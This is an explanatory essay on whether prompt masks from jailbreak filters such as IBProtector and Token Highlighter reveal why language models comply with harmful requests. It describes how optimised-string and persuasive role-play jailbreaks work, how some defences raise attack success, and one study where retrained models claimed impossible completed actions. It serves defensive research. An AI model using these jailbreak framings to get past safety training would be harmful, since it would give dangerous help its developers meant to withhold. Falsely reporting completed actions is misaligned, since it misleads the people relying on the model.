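# Do learned prompt masks show what makes a language model comply with harmful requests?

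## What prompt masks are and what they are said to explain

A prompt mask specifies, for each word or piece of a word in a prompt, whether a language model receives it intact or suppressed. In 2024 several groups of safety researchers built filters that use such masks to edit a user's prompt before it reaches a chatbot, in the hope that the chatbot will refuse dangerous requests it would otherwise have answered. People can also inspect which words were suppressed and which were left intact, and some of the researchers present this as an explanation.

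A filter can reduce harmful answers even if it fails to mark the words that caused them, so a filter that works doesn't necessarily explain why the model complied.

### Tokens, refusals and jailbreak prompts

Language models read and write text in tokens. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A token can also be a whole word or a punctuation mark, and "red" with a space in front of it may be a different token from "red" without one. The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and its layers revise those numbers until the model can assign a probability to every possible next token. A filter can therefore either replace a token with another or keep the token and alter its embedding, for instance by scaling down all the numbers, which has no equivalent in written text.

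Developers train public models to refuse certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. Another is adversarial training, in which developers write their own attacks and train the model to resist them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes both as useful but imperfect. Harmful compliance occurs when a model gives real help with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak prompt wraps or alters a harmful request so that the target model, the model under protection or study, complies.

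Attackers given ten tries at a jailbreak got past models' safeguards about half the time, according to developers' own figures, which Bengio and colleagues collected for models released up to July 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that human experts and attack programs can still consistently get past the safeguards of frontier systems, though it now takes them much more effort.

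Jailbreak prompts come in two broad kinds. The first contains a string that a program found by optimisation. The best-known such program, GCG, uses the target model's gradients (a measure of how the output changes as each input changes) to search for tokens that push the model towards agreeing. It appends the resulting string, which usually looks like gibberish, to the request. The second kind is fluent and tries to persuade the model with a persona, a fictional scene or a pretext. People write some of these prompts by hand, while attack programs such as PAIR and TAP use a second language model to reword the request repeatedly until the target complies.

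The difference matters for masks because an optimised string sits in one place and is fragile. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes random character edits in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences, cites published results in which the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses such a string, fell below 1 per cent once one in ten characters was edited. Random edits can therefore stop the attack without carrying any information about why the model complied.

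Fluent jailbreaks give a mask less to find. Pratap and colleagues define them partly by the absence of any compact set of tokens whose removal would neutralise the prompt, because the harmful content is the meaning of the whole. That is a definition, and their test of it is narrow. They ran a defence that deletes tokens from the end of the prompt and checks what remains, and the average attack success rate stayed at 13.16 per cent whether the defence could delete a tenth of the prompt or half of it. Deleting from the end cannot rule out a handful of decisive tokens scattered through the middle, which is just what a mask might pick out. (Readers who compare papers should also know that the audit groups PAIR with the optimised strings, whereas the filter papers below group it with the persuasive prompts.)

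With no defence, four of the six open models in the audit refused all 100 single-message prompts. Granite 4.1 complied with 56 and Phi-4 with 24. Attacks spread over four messages succeeded far more often, averaging 42 per cent against a conversation monitor. The 2024 filters were designed around single prompts and older models, chiefly Llama-2 and Vicuna.

### Masks, scores and the two meanings of "highlighted"

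Most masks begin as attribution scores. For a prompt of *n* tokens, an attribution method produces *n* numbers, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, each an estimate of how much one token influenced the output. A mask is cruder, and assigns each token either a 1 to keep it or a 0 to suppress it. Researchers have to choose a rule for turning scores into a mask, and changing that rule, for example by loosening the cut-off, changes which words are marked.

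The word "highlighted" has two opposite uses in this literature. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced IBProtector, a filter in which a small trained model keeps the highlighted tokens and replaces the rest with full stops. This is meant to bring out the unsafe parts "so that the target LLM itself can recognize them". In *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), the highlighted tokens are weakened instead. The filter uses gradients to find the tokens with the most influence on an agreeable opening sentence, then shrinks their embeddings. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) takes the same approach to attacks on models that read images, using attribution followed by masking.

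If a harmful request were wrapped in a long bedtime story, IBProtector, if it worked as intended, would highlight the request and blank out the story. Token Highlighter would highlight the story and weaken it. With either filter, the target model would receive much the same thing, the request without the story, and might well refuse. Yet the two sets of highlighted words would hardly overlap. IBProtector's would show what is harmful in the prompt, and only Token Highlighter's would concern what made the model comply.

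Published examples are less tidy than the bedtime story. In the worked example from Liu and colleagues, the kept text contains most of the harmful request and several fragments of the optimised string that GCG had added. The model refused, but the mask did not cleanly separate the harmful request from the attack.

Both papers make explanatory claims, though in different words. Liu and colleagues describe the kept parts as "serving as explanations within harmful instances" and offer "highlighted phrases as an explanation of harmful information". These explanations seem to be meant mainly for the target model, which has to refuse the request. They are less useful to people, and Liu and colleagues concede that the extracted text is "difficult for humans to understand". The quoted phrases do not amount to a claim about why the model complied, but a reader could easily take them that way.

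Hu and colleagues go further and say that their highlighted tokens "can be used to provide explanations of refusal responses" to end users and model developers. But the scores measure influence on an agreeable opening, not on a refusal. To explain a refusal, one must assume that the model refused because the filter weakened the tokens that would otherwise have made it agree. If the marked tokens would not have caused the model to comply, the explanation fails.

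The paper's evidence on this point is three examples. For a GCG prompt, every highlighted token fell inside the added string. For prompts from TAP, the highlights fell on role-play, storytelling and an instruction to begin the reply with an affirmation. In harmless questions, and in harmful ones without a jailbreak, they fell on words such as "How" and "Please" and on punctuation. That last result is partly due to the design, because the filter in these experiments always marks the top quarter of the tokens, even when none of them matters much.

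IBM now distributes the scoring step as an inspection tool. *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a demonstration notebook, describes it as a way to find the parts of a prompt "contributing to affirmative responses" and runs it on Qwen2.5-7B. On a prompt with an optimised string, the top-scoring unit is a piece of gibberish. On a role-play prompt, the sentence containing the harmful request scores 0.32, higher than the sentence that sets up the role, at 0.21. This conflicts with the expectation that the role-play causes compliance, so either that expectation or the tool may be wrong. The notebook also doesn't show the model's replies, so it is unclear whether the model complied with either prompt.

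Attribution results on newer models are just as hard to interpret. *First Token Matters* (2026) scores prompt tokens by their effect on whether a reasoning model opens with "Okay" or "Sorry". Instruction verbs and formatting such as line breaks get most of the weight, and the dangerous noun gets much less than it does in an ordinary chat model. However, the first harmful token in the list of scores ranks higher for the reasoning models than for the chat models. The explanation therefore depends on how one summarises the scores.

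### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers too often conflate two existing terms, plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

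Suppose a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a highlighter marks "wonderful" and "moving" in a review that the model classified as positive. If the model relies on the "9/10" at the end of the review, and would have given the same answer with both adjectives deleted, then the highlight is plausible because the words fit the answer, but unfaithful because the answer did not depend on them. Reading the review would not reveal this.

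Checking whether the highlights are useful also fails to show whether they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users learn to trust the answers with better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers. The paper therefore advises against using human judgement to test faithfulness at all, since people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need one.

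That advice applies to the three Token Highlighter examples. They look right because the reader already knows how the attack was built and sees the highlights fall on the parts the attacker crafted. This is evidence that the highlights are plausible. The highlights on "How" and on question marks look implausible but may still be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is a simplification, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will always differ from what the model did. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This is sensible advice for prompt masks, because a mask might be fairly faithful on optimised strings and poor on role-play, and a single verdict would hide the difference.

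*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a more precise way to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. It defines an attribution as faithful relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance if the scores predict, within that tolerance, how those interventions change the output. The interventions must also be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. This condition is hard for prompt filters to meet, because chatbots are not normally trained on prompts full of stray full stops or shrunken embeddings.

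Heat-maps, which colour tokens by their scores, also rest on the assumption, described but not endorsed by Jacovi and Goldberg, that each part of the input contributes independently. Persuasive jailbreaks fit this assumption poorly because a persona and a pretext may work only in combination, in which case no list of single-token scores can describe what happened. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) makes the same point about single-token highlights in fact-checking and studies scores for pairs of words and pairs of phrases as an alternative. Phrase pairs did best on most of the properties tested, but showed a tension between agreement with human annotators and comprehensiveness, the drop in the measured outcome when the selected tokens are removed. Sun also found that token highlights with high faithfulness scores were not necessarily good indicators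 of which supplied context a model had used, so a good score on a general test may not settle a reader's particular question.

### What a wrong mask would cost

Of the people who read these masks, auditors have the most at stake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists third-party audits among the measures that can flag risks before deployment, and an auditor who sees a model comply with a harmful request will want to know why. If a mask points to an odd string at the end of the prompt, the developer blocks such strings and the auditor approves the model. But if the model complied because of how the request was framed, it is released with that weakness. The auditor is in a similar position to the judge Jacovi and Goldberg describe, who consults a model's prediction of reoffending together with its explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the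 worst case, because the judge acts on it.

Filter designers can tolerate more error because they want fewer harmful answers, which they can count, and even an unfaithful mask can achieve that. An unfaithful mask becomes a problem when they treat it as a finding and design the next filter around it. Pratap and colleagues show that a defence based on a wrong belief about where an attack sits can make attacks more successful. SmoothLLM is designed for attack strings that small changes break, and on fluent prompts it raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24 to 38 per cent. Across the five single-message defences they tested, 11 of the 30 pairings of model and defence did worse than no defence.

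For people who choose training data, the harm from a wrong mask would come later and might be greater. Adversarial training needs examples, and a mask that is said to show what triggers compliance looks like a guide to which examples to write. Suppose the mask highlights role-play, but something else in the prompt triggered compliance. The team then trains the model to refuse role-play, novelists lose a useful tool, and the original jailbreak still works. Even a correct mask might mislead the team if they generalise from it. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that different jailbreak strategies may succeed for different reasons, and that a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks.

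## Stating the causal claim before testing it

Saying that a role-play or a string of gibberish made a model comply is a causal claim, and it can mean several things. A researcher can test it only after specifying what counts as harmful compliance, which other prompt to compare against, and how finely to divide the prompt into parts. Two researchers who make different choices can correctly identify different words in the same prompt as the cause.

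Take an invented prompt with a harmful request (R), a framing story (F) and an instruction about how the reply should begin (O). Suppose a researcher sends each combination of parts to a model many times and records how often the model gives real help:

| Parts of the prompt | Probability of harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| R alone | 0.02 |
| R and F | 0.60 |
| R and O | 0.55 |
| R, F and O | 0.90 |
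| Anything without R | 0 |

### What counts as harmful compliance

The cheapest way to fill in such a table is with a list of refusal phrases. A program searches each reply for the phrases, and a reply that contains none of them counts as a successful attack. Liu and colleagues used 34 phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an", "OpenAI" and "illegal". A reply that gave full instructions and warned that they were illegal would therefore count as a refusal. (Their criterion also requires a successful reply to attempt harmful content, but the list is the only test they give.)

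Phrase matching also fails to distinguish refusal from confusion. Liu and colleagues note that if their filter keeps too few tokens, the prompt may become meaningless to the model, which may answer "I'm sorry, but it's unclear...". Because the list contains "I'm sorry", this counts as a successful defence, although the model has not detected anything harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) uses a second language model as judge, with a separate "confused" label for such replies. It reports phrase matching only for comparison, because the method has known defects.

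The opposite error occurs when a model neither refuses nor helps. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight kinds of attack on three open models. Phrase matching counted 96.0 per cent of requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic as successful, but a judge model that scored the whole reply counted only 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to these requests and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

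Other papers also give evidence against phrase lists. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives an example of a reply that refuses and then supplies the harmful content. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), refusal patterns agreed with human labels 80.0 per cent of the time and overcounted refusals. Researchers still use phrase lists because they cost nothing to run. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a 30-phrase list to about 215,000 replies as its primary measure, with a judge model as a check.

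Token Highlighter, the filter that weakens influential tokens, relies on the probability of an agreeable opening. Hu and colleagues take a fixed sentence *y*, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and calculate how likely the model is to begin its reply with it. For a prompt *x* and a sentence of *m* tokens, this is

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁).

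The negative logarithm of this number is their "affirmation loss". Computing it takes one pass through the model, and unlike a phrase list, it has a gradient.

The opening of a reply doesn't reliably show whether a model will comply with a harmful request. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, found that models often follow an agreeable opening with an incomplete or off-topic reply. *JailbreakLens* (2024) tracked signals of refusal and agreement inside models as they wrote, and found that with less deceptive jailbreaks the refusal signal could be active at first and then fade.

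In the invented prompt, this measure could be badly wrong about the opening instruction, O. O tells the model how to begin, so it may make the agreeable sentence likely even when the prompt contains no harmful request and harmful compliance is 0. If O specified different opening words, the sentence might become less likely while harmful compliance rose. Hu and colleagues also build their mask on one outcome but score their filter on another, which is whether Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, counts a reply as a successful attack. A low attack success rate therefore doesn't show that the agreeable opening made the replies unsafe.

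Judge models read the whole reply, which is closer to what most people mean by harmful compliance. A widely used scoring scheme, StrongREJECT, asks the judge whether the model declined (*d* = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and how specific (*s*) and convincing (*c*) the reply is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues give the combined score as

*z* = (1 − *d*)(*s* + *c* − 2) / 8

and count anything above 0.5 as a success. A reply with ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625 and counts as harmful compliance, while one with two 3s scores exactly 0.5 and doesn't.

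Researchers disagree about how far to trust such judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. On a set of 400 replies, StrongREJECT matched the human labels 89.5 per cent of the time. JADES, the best judge, matched them 92.3 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent of the harmless replies. It splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. The same researchers made JADES and that set of replies, which may have helped it, but JADES also came first on a second set from another group.

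*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four judges performed close to chance against 6,642 human labels. However, people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy cases, so the result doesn't estimate how often judges err overall. It still matters for attack success rates, because those rates count flagged replies.

Some of the disagreement is about what harm means. The human labellers in that audit rated whether the model was trying to comply, so code that would never run could count as harmful, whereas StrongREJECT gives credit for specific and convincing content. A model can try to comply with a request it is unable to carry out. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, retrained models to comply with harmful requests and found that some then claimed to have completed actions that were impossible for them.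 Their experiments changed the models' weights rather than the prompts, but a jailbroken model could make similar false claims.

The choice of outcome can reverse a ranking within one paper. Liu and colleagues attacked an undefended Llama-2 with PAIR, which rewords requests persuasively, and GCG, which adds an optimised string. By the phrase list, PAIR succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts and GCG in 27.5 per cent. But when GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5, PAIR averaged 1.617 and GCG 2.517. Since no reply can score below 1, the PAIR replies that counted as successes averaged at most about 1.9, and a 2 means that the model gave a warning or some general information. Most of PAIR's lead may therefore have come from replies that avoided the listed phrases without helping much.

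A yes-or-no outcome is harder to apply to newer models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety rules allow, for instance by giving general guidance while withholding operational detail. Such a reply might open with an apology and still contain useful information, some of it possibly harmful.

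The number of attempts is part of the outcome too. Many tests count a request as a success if any of *K* replies is harmful. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. In the invented example, R alone succeeds 2 per cent of the time on one attempt but 64 per cent of the time over 50 attempts. With the story, the figure over 50 attempts is almost 100 per cent, so the story seems to add only 0.36, compared with 0.58 on a single attempt. The number of replies also made a difference when Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to Llama 2. Their judge counted no successes with one reply per request, but a success for half of the requests with 100 replies each.

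### Compared with which prompt

Removing the harmful request (R) from the full invented prompt lowers the probability of harmful compliance from 0.90 to 0. No other removal lowers it as much, so a method that ranks parts by the effect of removing them will put R first. That ranking is correct but uninformative, because a reply can't help with a request that isn't there. When the model receives R alone, it almost never complies.

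Comparing the full prompt with R alone shows why the model complied instead of refusing. The probability differs by 0.88, and all of that difference is due to the story and the opening instruction. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that causal claims in general have this form: one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Here, R rather than a harmless request caused a harmful answer rather than a harmless one, and F and O rather than no wrapping caused compliance rather than refusal. A mask that marks R can support only the first claim. An auditor who wants to know why the safeguards failed needs a comparison that holds R fixed.

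Some evidence from inside models suggests that the two comparisons pick out different things. *Before the Last Token* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe missed 250 jailbreak prompts when it read the state at the final token. In 87 of them, the researchers could find the original request word for word. The probe scored that request at 0.998 out of 1 for harmfulness, but gave only 0.174 at the end of the prompt. The low final score is expected, since these prompts were chosen because the probe missed them. But the request itself still registered as harmful, so its presence alone can't explain why the end of the prompt looked safe.

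However, "the same request put plainly" can be worded in more than one way. Yuan and colleagues gave an earlier OpenAI model, o3, two versions of a request for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. The model answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. If a researcher used the engineering version as the plain request, a framing story might appear to have no effect, because the model would comply without it.

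### But-for causes and redundant causes

Lawyers call something a but-for cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) builds a theory of causation on the same idea. With R held fixed, removing only the story from the invented prompt lowers the probability of harmful compliance from 0.90 to 0.55, a drop of 0.35. Removing only the opening instruction lowers it to 0.60, a drop of 0.30. Removing both lowers it to 0.02. This drop of 0.88 is well above 0.65, the sum of the two separate drops, because each part partly compensates when the other is missing.

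The but-for test is less clear-cut when the model's replies are probabilistic. Suppose the researcher runs the full prompt with 100 random seeds, then removes the story and runs it again with the same seeds. The model complies 90 times with the story and 55 times without it, so at least 35 of the 90 harmful replies depended on the story. At most 45 did, because only 45 of the runs without the story produced no harmful reply. The story is therefore a but-for cause of some harmful replies but not others, even though the prompt is the same each time.

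The redundancy becomes complete if the researcher records only whether the model complies more often than not. It does so with the full prompt, without F, and without O, but not when both are removed. Neither part is then a but-for cause, although together they turned a refusal into compliance. Philosophers call such causes redundant, and the standard example is two assassins who each fire a fatal shot at the same moment. A leave-one-out method, which deletes one part at a time, would not detect either cause.

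Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a remedy in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). Their definition lets us change some other factors before checking whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause. If O is absent, removing F changes the answer from yes to no, so F counts as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to O. This fits the intuition that both assassins are killers. The drawback is that we have to test combinations of parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each part added.

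Statisticians have long used the term "interaction" for cases where the effect of one factor depends on another. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), Ronald Fisher advocated factorial experiments, which vary several factors together to measure their interactions. In the table, the story adds 0.58 without the opening instruction and only 0.35 with it, so the interaction is −0.23. The story also interacts strongly with the request, since it adds nothing when R is absent.

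The negative sign is hard to interpret because probabilities can't exceed 1. When O is present, only 45 per cent of replies are not already harmful, and adding the story makes 35 percentage points of them harmful, or 78 per cent of that remainder. When O is absent, the remainder is 98 per cent, and adding the story makes 58 points of it harmful, or 59 per cent. By this measure, the story has a larger effect when the opening instruction is present. Whether the two parts weaken or reinforce each other depends on the scale, so a claim about their interaction has to specify one.

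Interactions also appear in tests on real models. In *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, Tang, Pitis and McIlraith measure how much more likely a safe reference reply is than an unsafe one under the model, averaged over tokens. They then delete each instruction from the full prompt and, separately, add it to a minimal version. In their privacy example, an instruction about handling conflicts was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful when added to the minimal one, so either test alone would have been misleading. The experiments covered five hand-built cases on a model with one billion parameters, so they show that such reversals can happen but provide little evidence of how common they are.

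### How finely to divide the prompt

Tang and colleagues work with whole sentences, while the prompt filters mark tokens, and the choice of unit can change the causal conclusion. If the researcher treats the story and the opening instruction as a single wrapper, removing it lowers compliance by 0.88, but the test doesn't show that the two parts are redundant. The wrapper is a but-for cause of nearly every harmful reply. That finding is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the wrapping mattered, but a developer can't use it to decide which half to defend against.

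Dividing the story more finely creates the opposite problem. Suppose F is forty tokens long. Deleting any one of them would probably leave the story intelligible, so each token might seem to have almost no effect, even though the whole story accounts for a drop of 0.35. A token can also have a large effect for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, deleting "not" from the opening instruction might reverse its meaning. The model's behaviour would then change as much because of the new instruction as because of the loss of the old one.

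Sentences avoid some of these problems but may combine parts that a researcher wants to separate. If one sentence contains both the harmful request (R) and the instruction about how to begin (O), deleting it always reduces harmful compliance to 0, whatever effect the instruction had. The researcher would have to rewrite the sentence to keep R and drop O, then check that the new wording of R had no effect of its own.

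These choices turn "the role-play caused the harmful answer" into a claim that an experiment could refute. For the invented prompt, the claim might be that deleting the story's sentences, while leaving the request and the opening instruction unchanged, lowers the share of single replies that score above 0.5 on StrongREJECT from 90 to 55 per cent.

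## How a filter learns which tokens to keep

IBProtector, a filter designed by Liu and colleagues, keeps some tokens of a prompt and replaces the rest with full stops. Its extractor, a small model separate from the chatbot, learns which tokens to keep from examples that pair a prompt with the reply the designers want, not from experiments like those on the invented prompt. Training adjusts the masks to make the chatbot more likely to give that reply. What an auditor can learn from a finished mask therefore depends on which replies the designers chose and what else the training rewards.

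### The information bottleneck

In 1999, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, which compresses one thing as far as possible while keeping what it reveals about another. *JailMeter* (2026), which uses the idea to strip irrelevant text from chatbots' replies before judging them, describes the goal as a "minimal yet sufficient representation of the input". A forecaster who keeps only air pressure and humidity from a day of sensor readings has achieved this if no other reading would improve the prediction of rain.

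The formal version relies on mutual information. I(*A*; *B*) measures how much learning *A* reduces one's uncertainty about *B*, and it is 0 when the two are independent. Let *X* be the prompt, *S* the part of it that passes through the filter, and *Y* the expected response. Liu and colleagues look for the *S* that minimises

*α* I(*X*; *S*) − I(*Y*; *S*).

The first term grows as more of the prompt passes through, and the second grows as *S* better predicts the response. The weight *α* sets how much predictive accuracy to give up for a more compressed prompt.

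Nobody can calculate these quantities for long texts. The first would require the probability of each shortened prompt across every prompt that anyone might write. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced both with losses, which are numbers that a computer can calculate and training is designed to reduce.

### From prompt to mask

The extractor consists of TinyLlama-1.1B, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and one small added layer. It reads a prompt of *T* tokens and gives each one a keep-probability *π*ₜ between 0 and 1, where *t* is the token's position. The filter then flips a weighted coin for each token, so that the mask value *M*ₜ is 1 (keep) with probability *π*ₜ and 0 (suppress) otherwise. In terms of embeddings, the masked prompt has at position *t*

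*X*′ₜ = *M*ₜ*X*ₜ + (1 − *M*ₜ)*μ*,

where *X*ₜ is the original token's embedding and *μ* is the full stop's. (Other replacement tokens gave different success rates.) The target model reads *X*′ and replies as usual. Its own weights stay frozen throughout.

Training needs a gradient at every position, so the method can't simply delete the unwanted tokens. The coin flips cause a similar problem, because a value that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues work around this with a straight-through estimator, which uses the 0s and 1s to build the masked prompt but treats the jump as smooth when updating the extractor. They acknowledge that the estimator has little theoretical support, although it works in practice.

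In the published algorithm, the filter samples masks at random in use as well as in training, so the same prompt can receive different masks on different runs. A token with a keep-probability of 0.7 would be suppressed in about three runs out of ten. The probabilities therefore show what the extractor learned better than a single mask does.

The extractor computes each token's keep-probability from the prompt up to and including that token. If a jailbreak prompt and a children's story begin with the same twenty words, those words get the same scores in both. If the framing story (F) in the invented prompt comes before the harmful request (R), the extractor has to score the story before it has processed the request, even though the story has no effect on harmful compliance without the request. An optimised string at the end of a prompt doesn't pose this problem, because the extractor has already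 processed the request.

Liu and colleagues tried a version in which each score also depends on the last few keep-or-suppress decisions. It still couldn't use later tokens, and it blocked fewer attacks than the standard version. On Vicuna, PAIR's persuasive prompts succeeded 24.2 per cent of the time against this version and 19.2 per cent against the standard one. For GCG's optimised strings, the figures were 9.2 and 1.7 per cent.

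### The three losses

The informativeness loss stands in for the prediction term. Let *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on be the tokens of the expected response. The loss is

Σₖ [ −log P(*y*ₖ | *X*′, *y*₁, …, *y*ₖ₋₁) + KL(*P*′ₖ ‖ *P*ₖ) ].

The first part is small when the masked prompt makes the expected response likely. In the second part, *P*′ₖ is the target model's full set of probabilities for the next token, given the masked prompt and the expected response so far. *P*ₖ is the same thing with the original prompt. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

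KL(*P*′ ‖ *P*) = Σᵥ *P*′(*v*) log(*P*′(*v*) / *P*(*v*)),

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is 0 only when the two sets match, so this part penalises masks that change the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues added it to protect ordinary answers and to prevent "signalling", in which the mask itself gives away the answer.

The compactness loss stands in for the compression term:

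Σₜ [ *π*ₜ log(*π*ₜ / *r*) + (1 − *π*ₜ) log((1 − *π*ₜ) / (1 − *r*)) ].

Here *r* is the share of tokens the filter should keep by default, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.5. Each term is the divergence between a token's keep-or-drop distribution and one that keeps the token with probability *r*.

The continuity loss discourages masks that chop the text into fragments. It is the sum of the jumps between neighbouring keep-probabilities, divided by the length of the prompt:

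(1/*T*) Σₜ |*π*ₜ₊₁ − *π*ₜ|.

Training minimises the total

informativeness + *α* × (compactness + *λ* × continuity),

with *α* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1 by default.

### What the losses reward

The expected response is an ordinary answer for an ordinary question and a refusal for a jailbreak prompt. Liu and colleagues' diagram of the system shows example refusals that begin "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". The extractor therefore learns to keep tokens that help the target model refuse. The model's harmful answer to the original prompt is not in the training data, so it doesn't affect which tokens the extractor learns to keep.

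The model's tendency to comply does affect the loss in one place, the first token of the reply. *P*₁ gives the model's probabilities for that token after the unmasked jailbreak prompt, and most of the weight may be on a word such as "Sure". The divergence from *P*₁ is smallest when the masked prompt produces the same probabilities. This part of the informativeness loss can therefore favour compliance, which works against the part that favours refusal.

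As printed in the paper, the informativeness loss is as high for a perfect refusal as for an untouched jailbreak prompt, and is lowest somewhere between the two. If the mask changes nothing, the divergence is 0 and the first part of the loss contributes −log *P*ₖ(*y*ₖ) for each token of the refusal. If the mask makes the refusal certain, the first part is 0 and the divergence contributes the same amount.

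For example, suppose the model can open with only two words, "Sorry" and "Sure", and the jailbreak prompt has lowered the probability of "Sorry" to 0.05. The loss for that first word (using natural logarithms) is about 3.0 if the masked prompt leaves the probability at 0.05, and also if it raises it to 1. The loss is lowest, about 1.5, when the probability is 0.40. A single extractor that must keep or drop each token whole, across many prompts, won't reach 0.40 every time, and in practice most masked jailbreak prompts led to refusals. But the loss partly rewards keeping whatever made the model comply, so a kept token need not be one that helped it refuse.

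Despite its name, the compactness loss with *r* = 0.5 favors keep-probabilities near 0.5 over the smallest possible mask. The penalty for a token is 0 at a keep-probability of 0.5, about 0.08 at 0.7, 0.37 at 0.9 and 0.69 at 1. It is symmetrical, so a keep-probability of 0.1 has the same penalty as one of 0.9. The loss therefore discourages masks that are nearly certain to keep or drop each token, even if they drop almost the whole prompt. A mask that gives every token a keep-probability of 0.5 has no penalty, although it keeps about half the prompt.

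If a token has no influence on the reply, keeping or suppressing it doesn't change the informativeness loss, and the compactness loss pulls its keep-probability towards 0.5. A sampled mask would then keep about half of the irrelevant tokens, and anyone reading the mask as an explanation couldn't tell them from the tokens that mattered.

The trained masks seem to keep more than half of the text. Liu and colleagues compared masked prompts with the originals on two measures of text similarity. Both scores were above 0.75, about the same as for prompts with a random tenth masked. When they lowered *r*, the filter replaced more tokens and fewer attacks succeeded, but the model also answered fewer ordinary questions.

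The continuity loss adds much less to the total than the compactness loss, because it is averaged over the prompt while the compactness loss is summed. In a 100-token prompt, keep-probabilities that alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 are about as fragmented as they can be while staying fairly close to 0 or 1. Even then, the weighted continuity loss is 0.4 and the weighted compactness loss is 18.4. This may be why the masked prompts in the paper are still choppy, and why changing *λ* made little difference to the defence.

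### Training and results

Liu and colleagues started with AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. For each target model, they used two attacks, PAIR and GCG, to produce 520 jailbreak prompts each. They trained the extractor on 400 prompts from each attack and 400 ordinary questions from TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset. Training took 15 to 25 minutes. They tested the filter on the other 120 prompts from each attack and on 230 TriviaQA questions.

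| Target model and test | No filter | IBProtector |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B: PAIR attacks that succeeded | 87.5% | 19.2% |
| Vicuna-13B: GCG attacks that succeeded | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Vicuna-13B: ordinary questions answered | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama-2-7B: PAIR attacks that succeeded | 67.5% | 16.7% |
| Llama-2-7B: GCG attacks that succeeded | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2-7B: ordinary questions answered | 98.7% | 97.0% |

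On Vicuna, the filter reduced the number of successful PAIR prompts from 105 of 120 to 23, and the number of successful GCG prompts from 99 to 2. These counts rely on the list of refusal phrases, which can lead to a confused reply being counted as a refusal. But GPT-4's average harmfulness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell on Vicuna, from 3.008 to 1.483 for PAIR and from 4.300 to 1.042 for GCG. The lower ratings make it more likely that the replies really were less harmful, but they don't show whether the model recognised the harmful request or just failed to understand the prompt.

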